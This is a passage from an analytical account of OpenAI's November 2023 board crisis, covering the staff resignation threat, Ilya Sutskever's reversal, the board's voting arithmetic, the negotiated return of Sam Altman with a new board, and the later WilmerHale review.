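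These interviews are the best evidence that many signatories were bluffing, but Business Insider's sources were few and anonymous, and they spoke after winning, when it was easy to say that they had never meant to go. One employee disagreed with the others, and thought people would have joined Microsoft, then left at the first opportunity for start-ups such as Anthropic, Cohere or Hugging Face. That outcome is more believable than 745 people staying at Microsoft, and it would have been just as bad for the directors.

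Employees who disliked Microsoft could still leave OpenAI, so that dislike was less likely to keep them than the board might have hoped. Marc Benioff of Salesforce was offering to match researchers' salaries, and Altman and Brockman had their plan for Phoenix. If the right 100 researchers among the 745 had left with Altman, OpenAI would have lost much of its ability to build the next model.

Probably some signatories would have left within days, starting with the people closest to Altman and Brockman, and most would have waited to see what happened to those who left. The threat that 745 people would resign together was therefore a bluff, but the warning that the directors would lose the people they most needed was credible.

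### Whether the board could have tested the threat

By the end of Monday, the directors were still refusing to resign and were ready to find out whether employees would really leave, according to one source in a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times. The easiest way to find out was to do nothing. The employees had set no deadline, and with Thanksgiving on Thursday, exhausted staff might have felt differently after a few days with their families. But customers were already looking at competitors, and recruiters would have kept working through the holiday.

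A secret ballot run by an outside firm would have been quicker and would have removed the pressure from colleagues, but employees would still have had a reason to bluff. An employee who wanted Altman back but had no intention of leaving would still have ticked "I will resign", because that answer was the most likely to make the board give in. To learn more, the directors needed employees to do something that a person who was bluffing would be unwilling to do, such as signing a contract with Microsoft. There may have been no contracts to sign on Monday. Nadella said that OpenAI's people were in the process of joining but, as The Decoder noted, did not explain what that meant.

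The directors' most useful step would have been to ask perhaps 30 researchers and engineers OpenAI could not do without, in private, what would make them stay for a month. Some would have refused to talk. Others might have asked for the evidence against Altman, Shear's inquiry, or a guarantee about the share sale, and the board could have offered at least the inquiry. These conversations would have been much easier on Saturday, before anyone had signed anything, than on Monday, when staying meant going back on a public statement.

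Even if the employees had been bluffing about quitting, the directors would have gained very little by refusing their demands. Nearly everyone at OpenAI had told the directors in writing that they were incapable of overseeing the company. The directors would have had to run it with a chief executive the staff barely knew, while employees who had stayed for their equity looked for better jobs. If the employees had carried out their threat, the board could not have brought all the researchers back by changing its mind later.

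On Monday night, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote to staff that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning "when everyone's had a little more sleep". She asked them to be patient and told them there was a plan. The employees had threatened to resign "imminently", but the managers who wanted Altman back needed them to stay a little longer, because the threat would be useless once they had carried it out.

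## Sutskever's change of side and the settlement

Ilya Sutskever, a director, had signed Altman's removal on Thursday and told Altman about it on Friday. By Monday morning he had signed the staff letter and was threatening to quit unless the whole board resigned, himself included. His change of side gave Altman's supporters only one of the board's four votes. The other three directors could have carried on without Sutskever, but they agreed to take Altman back less than two days later.

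### From the Friday call to the Monday apology

On Friday's video call, Sutskever, speaking for the board, told Altman that he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. Altman, who was in a Las Vegas hotel getting ready to watch a Formula 1 race, asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Hao interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees.

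Sutskever defended the removal to the staff later that day and then stayed off the internet for most of the weekend. Reuters reported that he testified he did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and the staff. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports that he also did not know at first about the employees' revolt.

Sutskever can't have been as cut off as this sounds. Employees had asked him on Friday whether the removal was a coup, and Jakub Pachocki, the research director who appears in his memo, resigned that day. Sutskever was on the board's calls over the weekend and in the meeting where senior managers told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. He probably didn't realize how many employees agreed with the managers, because much of their support for Altman on Saturday and Sunday appeared on social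 media.

Sutskever signed the letter before Murati told Microsoft's Kevin Scott about it early on Monday. By 7:45 a.m. in San Francisco, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) had reported his threat to quit and his public apology in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions", had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company.

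Sutskever apologised for what he had done to the company, but he did not say that Altman had been honest with the board, and he has never withdrawn the accusations in his memo. He said at his deposition that when he sent the memo, he had thought the appropriate action was "termination".

Sutskever had also signed a letter telling the directors, including himself, that they were not competent to oversee OpenAI. If he had only wanted to leave the board, he could have resigned that morning, but that would have left three directors who all still supported the removal. By staying, he gave Altman's supporters a vote and someone on the board's calls.

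### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever said he changed sides to try to save OpenAI. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he told the jury, as Calcalist reported. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, reports that he changed sides after Microsoft had offered to hire all the staff and most of them had threatened to leave.

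This reason flatters Sutskever, who still owned a large stake in OpenAI when he gave it. But it fits what he wrote on Monday about reuniting the company, when he had no lawsuit to think about. It also fits his rejection of Toner's view that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, even though few people at OpenAI took the dangers of AI more seriously than he did. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he told his team in 2023, according to excerpts from Hao's book in Fortune (2025). He thought researchers would need protection from governments that wanted the technology. Someone with such high expectations for OpenAI's work would have been very reluctant to see the company break up.

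Wang's account of Sutskever's testimony may have combined two separate answers. Wang quotes him as saying "I simply care" and "I didn't want it to be destroyed", and as calling the situation a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last attempt. Wang connects these remarks with the decision to remove Altman, but other reporters heard Sutskever say very similar things about the decision to bring Altman back. "Hail Mary" also fits signing a petition against his own board better than a vote he expected to win by four to two.

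Fear for the company can explain Sutskever's change of mind only if he hadn't felt it on Thursday, and apparently he hadn't. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, in which case OpenAI would lose little more than a chief executive. By Monday it looked likely to lose most of its research staff. Sutskever could therefore have decided that removing Altman would do too much damage, even if his opinion of Altman hadn't improved.

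The proposed merger with Anthropic may have pushed him in the same direction. He told the jury that he was "not excited" about it, though in his deposition he had said "very unhappy." But the talks ended almost as soon as they began, and he did not sign the letter until Monday. If the merger had been his main reason for changing sides, he had less reason to do so after the talks ended. It probably made him trust the other three less, because they had been willing to consider handing OpenAI's leadership to a competitor. After the merger failed, they chose Shear, whom the staff did not want, so Sutskever had no reason to expect that he would like their next decision better.

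People Sutskever knew well also appealed to him. The Wall Street Journal reported that week that employees had argued with him at length, and that Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife, had cried and pleaded with him at OpenAI's offices to change his mind. Sutskever had officiated at the Brockmans' wedding. The report relied on unnamed sources, and in the testimony made public so far, he has not given the conversation as his reason for changing sides. It probably had some effect, since he had written a critical memo about her husband and helped take away his board seat, and Greg Brockman had then quit the company they had founded together.

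Musk's lawyers pursued money as Sutskever's motive. Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in the autumn of 2025, so he held roughly 1 percent. At the $86 billion valuation of the 2023 share sale, 1 percent would have been worth $860 million. That figure is only a rough guide to what he had at risk, because new investors had since diluted the earlier holders, OpenAI had restructured, and he may have sold some of his stake.

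At the deposition, Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked Sutskever whether he had been worried about losing his equity. Sutskever answered, "I was not concerned." Molo had just directed his attention "specifically to the Saturday after Altman's firing", so the denial strictly covers only that day, when Sutskever still seems to have supported the removal. Molo began to ask about the equity again a little later but withdrew the question.

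Even so, money is unconvincing as Sutskever's main motive. Someone who cared most about the value of his stake would not have dismissed a popular chief executive a few weeks before the share sale. Sutskever might have first thought about his savings on Monday, when he saw they were in danger, but everything else he cared about at OpenAI was in danger too.

Musk, who had helped recruit Sutskever to OpenAI, asked at the time what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*). Many people took this to mean that OpenAI had made a dangerous discovery. But Sutskever's memo and testimony are about how Altman treated his managers and whether he told the truth, and such a discovery would make it harder to explain why Sutskever wanted Altman back three days later.

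Sutskever probably changed sides mainly because he feared that OpenAI would collapse. This explanation has the best evidence and accounts for the timing, since the threat became much more serious overnight between Sunday and Monday. The merger talks and the personal appeals would have made it easier for him to act on that fear and oppose his fellow directors.

### Three votes against one

The bylaws OpenAI (2017) filed with California gave each director one vote on who sat on the board. If those rules still applied in 2023, the numbers were as follows. The last two rows are hypothetical.

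| Situation | Directors | Votes needed to act | For keeping Altman out | For his return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, when the four signed | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Friday, after Altman and Brockman lost their seats | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Monday, after Sutskever changed sides | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| If D'Angelo had joined Sutskever | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| If Toner or McCauley had then resigned | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

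After Monday, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had the three votes they needed. They could have removed Sutskever from the board, since the bylaws required no cause for removal.

Sutskever's change of side made it harder for the other three directors to act quickly. In Delaware, directors can normally act without a meeting only if they all sign, but a corporation's members can act if a majority sign. OpenAI's bylaws made its directors its members too, so on Thursday Sutskever and the other three probably used both powers. They could remove Altman and Brockman from the board as a majority of the members, and then all sign as the entire remaining board to dismiss Altman as chief executive. From Monday, Sutskever could refuse to sign. The other three still had a majority, but they would have had to remove him first or hold a meeting, which the usual 48 hours' notice would have delayed until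 Wednesday.

D'Angelo's vote now mattered most. If he too had decided that Altman should return, the board would have split two against two, and neither side could have elected or removed anyone. Altman's supporters would then have needed Toner or McCauley either to vote with them or to resign, since a resignation would have left D'Angelo and Sutskever with a majority of the three remaining directors.

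This adds significance to the OpenAI lawyer's warning that Toner must resign immediately. Her resignation would have removed an opponent of Altman's and also lowered the number of votes needed to bring him back. The lawyer may not have been thinking about votes at all, but by refusing to leave before the board had a settlement, Toner kept her side able to block one it disliked.

### Why the majority gave way

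No outsider could have forced the three directors out quickly. Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (2023) reports that nonprofit directors very commonly choose their own successors, and quotes an expert who said there was "a whole boatload of scholarship" on how rarely anyone enforces the rules against nonprofits. The tax authorities or a state attorney general might eventually have investigated, but were very unlikely to do so by Thanksgiving.

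Altman later said in a podcast interview, which came up at the trial, that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider. Altman himself ran the campaign to reverse the decision, but he was right that the board had less control in practice than its legal power implied.

With their majority, the directors could still appoint officers, refuse to resign and choose their successors, but they could not make researchers come to work or stop Microsoft from hiring them. Shear was also threatening to leave, so OpenAI might soon have been without a chief executive again.

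Sutskever's change of side made all of this worse for the remaining directors. Until Monday they could tell employees that OpenAI's chief scientist, who had worked with Altman for eight years and understood the technology, had seen the evidence and agreed with them. Now only three directors, none of whom worked at OpenAI, still defended the removal. Anyone who doubted the evidence could point out that the person who had compiled most of it regretted acting on it. Sutskever had not said that the evidence was wrong, but few employees were likely to notice the distinction on a morning when he and hundreds of them were signing the same letter.

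The three directors could have held out and lost most of the staff, or resigned at once and let Altman's supporters choose the whole board. They could also use their remaining votes to bargain over who would supervise Altman after he returned, but this only made sense while there was still a company to bargain over. If the researchers had started signing contracts with Microsoft, Altman would have needed nothing from the board. The directors therefore had a good reason to settle on Tuesday, even if they thought many employees were bluffing.

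### Choosing the new directors

A deal for Altman's return had been close once before. The Verge reported that on Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but then missed the deadline for settling it. On Sunday, according to Bloomberg, Murati, Lightcap and Jason Kwon were pressing for a new board, and Altman's side wanted the directors to clear him of wrongdoing. Investors had drawn up a list of possible directors that included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Other reports mentioned Altman's friend Brian Chesky and the businesswoman Laurene Powell Jobs.

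The parties mostly disagreed about who would be on the board. A board of Altman's friends would have freed him from oversight, and a board chosen by the old directors might have dismissed him again.

D'Angelo, who had been looking for a compromise since Sunday, seems to have done much of the negotiating for the board. He had advantages that the other two lacked, since he ran a technology company and nobody had quoted him as saying that OpenAI's destruction might be acceptable. Altman had tried to push Toner off the board a few weeks earlier, so she was poorly placed to reassure him.

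On Tuesday 21 November Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, in a group text. When lawyers first released the thread, they had blacked out the names. GeekWire published many of them after Nadella's testimony in May 2026. These are some of the people the four men considered:

| Candidate | Background | Response in the thread or at the trial |
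|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | "Strong, strong no" from Scott; Nadella also objected |
| Bing Gordon | Venture investor and former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great" |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her |
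| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television Group | Smith suggested her as "solid, thoughtful, calm" |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith suggested her; Scott thought her "very reasonable" |
| Kevin Scott | Microsoft's chief technology officer | He offered, "not really serious"; Nadella disliked the idea |

Scott also went through a longer list, which included Jeff Weiner, the former chief executive of LinkedIn, and Emilie Choi, the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nearly everyone on it had run or financed a large organisation. Molo asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he wanted OpenAI's board to have "the right sort of maturity" so that the company didn't blow up.

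By the evening Altman was proposing a board that included none of these people. Its members would be Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, and Altman would be chief executive without a seat. Smith thought Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was smart "but so mercurial" and "too risky a proposition". Altman said he would accept Summers given their conversations and the state of the talks. He added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked if he could phone Summers that night, and Altman sent him the number.

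Altman wrote about Summers as someone he was prepared to accept, which suggests that the directors proposed Summers or that the choice was a compromise with them. If Altman had been free to choose, he could presumably have found someone he did not need to apologise for.

Musk's lawyers used the thread to argue that Microsoft had great influence over a board on which it had no seat. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. Both points are correct, and the directors did have the final vote. But Altman held no office at OpenAI that day, so he had no authority to give anyone a say in choosing its directors.

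But Altman was asking for something close to Microsoft's consent. Nadella acknowledged that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. That was a reasonable concern for an investor, but a strange basis for choosing the directors of a charity whose duty is to humanity. Still, none of Microsoft's candidates joined the first board on Tuesday, and Summers did, despite Smith's objection. The thread is good evidence that Microsoft could keep people tied to its competitors off Altman's list, but weaker evidence that it chose the board.

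### What each side gave up

OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday. The table compares its terms with what Altman, the managers or the staff had wanted.

| Issue | What Altman's side wanted | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Altman | Altman |
| The four directors | All four to resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, and D'Angelo stayed |
| New directors | Taylor and Will Hurd, in the staff letter | Taylor, as chairman, and Summers |
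| Altman's and Brockman's former seats | Both had been directors until Friday | Neither returned to the board |
| The accusations against Altman | The directors to clear him | An investigation |

Altman gave up more than accounts of his triumphant return suggest. He had to accept D'Angelo as a director, and he returned without his own board seat and with an inquiry into his conduct about to start. The inquiry had been part of Shear's plan, and it was kept after Shear left as chief executive.

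The old directors gave up their attempt to remove Altman as chief executive. In return, they got a board that he did not control, at least at first, and kept one director, D'Angelo, who had seen the evidence. D'Angelo could tell Taylor and Summers what Altman had said to the previous board, but the two newcomers could together outvote him on the three-member board.

The old board also had to approve all this. California Insider reported that Altman, questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, agreed that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. Approval required three of the four directors' votes. Reuters reports that Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman, so if the directors followed their bylaws, at least two of D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley did too, including at least one of Toner and McCauley, who both still defend the dismissal.

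Sutskever posted that no sentence in any language could convey how happy he was. He lost his board seat despite having apologised, while D'Angelo, who had not publicly joined the revolt, kept his. Altman's supporters no longer needed Sutskever once they had his vote, and the other directors had no reason to want him as their representative.

A week later Altman said he felt "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, whom Business Insider's *Sam Altman says he harbors 'zero ill will'* (2023) already described as a former board member. Sutskever left OpenAI the following May (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. That company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised more than $3 billion, and investors last valued it at $32 billion, according to Calcalist. By October 2025 Sutskever had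 not spoken to Altman for about ten months or a year.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board commissioned an investigation into Altman's performance as chief executive and the old board's reasons for firing him, according to a note on the crisis that the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) published while the work was going on. A special committee oversaw the investigation. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed Sutskever among others. At his deposition, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. When Eddy asked about the integrity of the investigation, Sutskever would neither criticise nor endorse it, because by then he had been "too removed" from it.

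OpenAI announced the outcome of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024. It said the firm had interviewed dozens of people, including members of the earlier board, and examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors had led to his removal. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond.

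WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal was much narrower than a verdict in his favour, though many people took it as one and OpenAI presented it that way. Conduct that mandates removal leaves a board no choice, and very little short of fraud would meet that standard. A chief executive can repeatedly mislead the directors in ways that would justify dismissal without requiring it. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, meaning they were entitled to decide as they did. Toner and McCauley could accept both findings and still think they had been right to remove him.

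OpenAI did not publish the lawyers' reasoning, which makes the finding harder to interpret. Based on OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale could have concluded either that Altman was truthful and the directors misunderstood him, or that he was untruthful but the company was better off keeping him. According to Farrow and Marantz in The New Yorker, many employees and executives had expected a written report, but OpenAI released none. Altman later recalled that people who joined the board afterwards had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this.

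The dispute over the briefings matters because later directors had to supervise Altman. If they heard a full account of what the lawyers had found, the secrecy affected only outsiders. If they didn't, some of them may have known little more about the accusations than anyone who had read OpenAI's announcement. There can be good reasons for keeping such findings private. A published report might have identified Murati and other witnesses who still worked for Altman, and it would have given Musk, who had sued OpenAI the week before the announcement, material for his case. OpenAI could have addressed the concern about witnesses by leaving out names.

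Along with the findings, Taylor announced that Altman would rejoin the board, so the main limit Altman had accepted in November lasted less than four months. Three others joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the November texts, so one of Microsoft's candidates eventually reached the board. The appointments brought the board to seven members and reduced D'Angelo from one vote in three to one in seven.

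Brockman, who had been chairman until the day of the removal, did not get his seat back. Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. D'Angelo was still on the board with Altman at the time of the trial.
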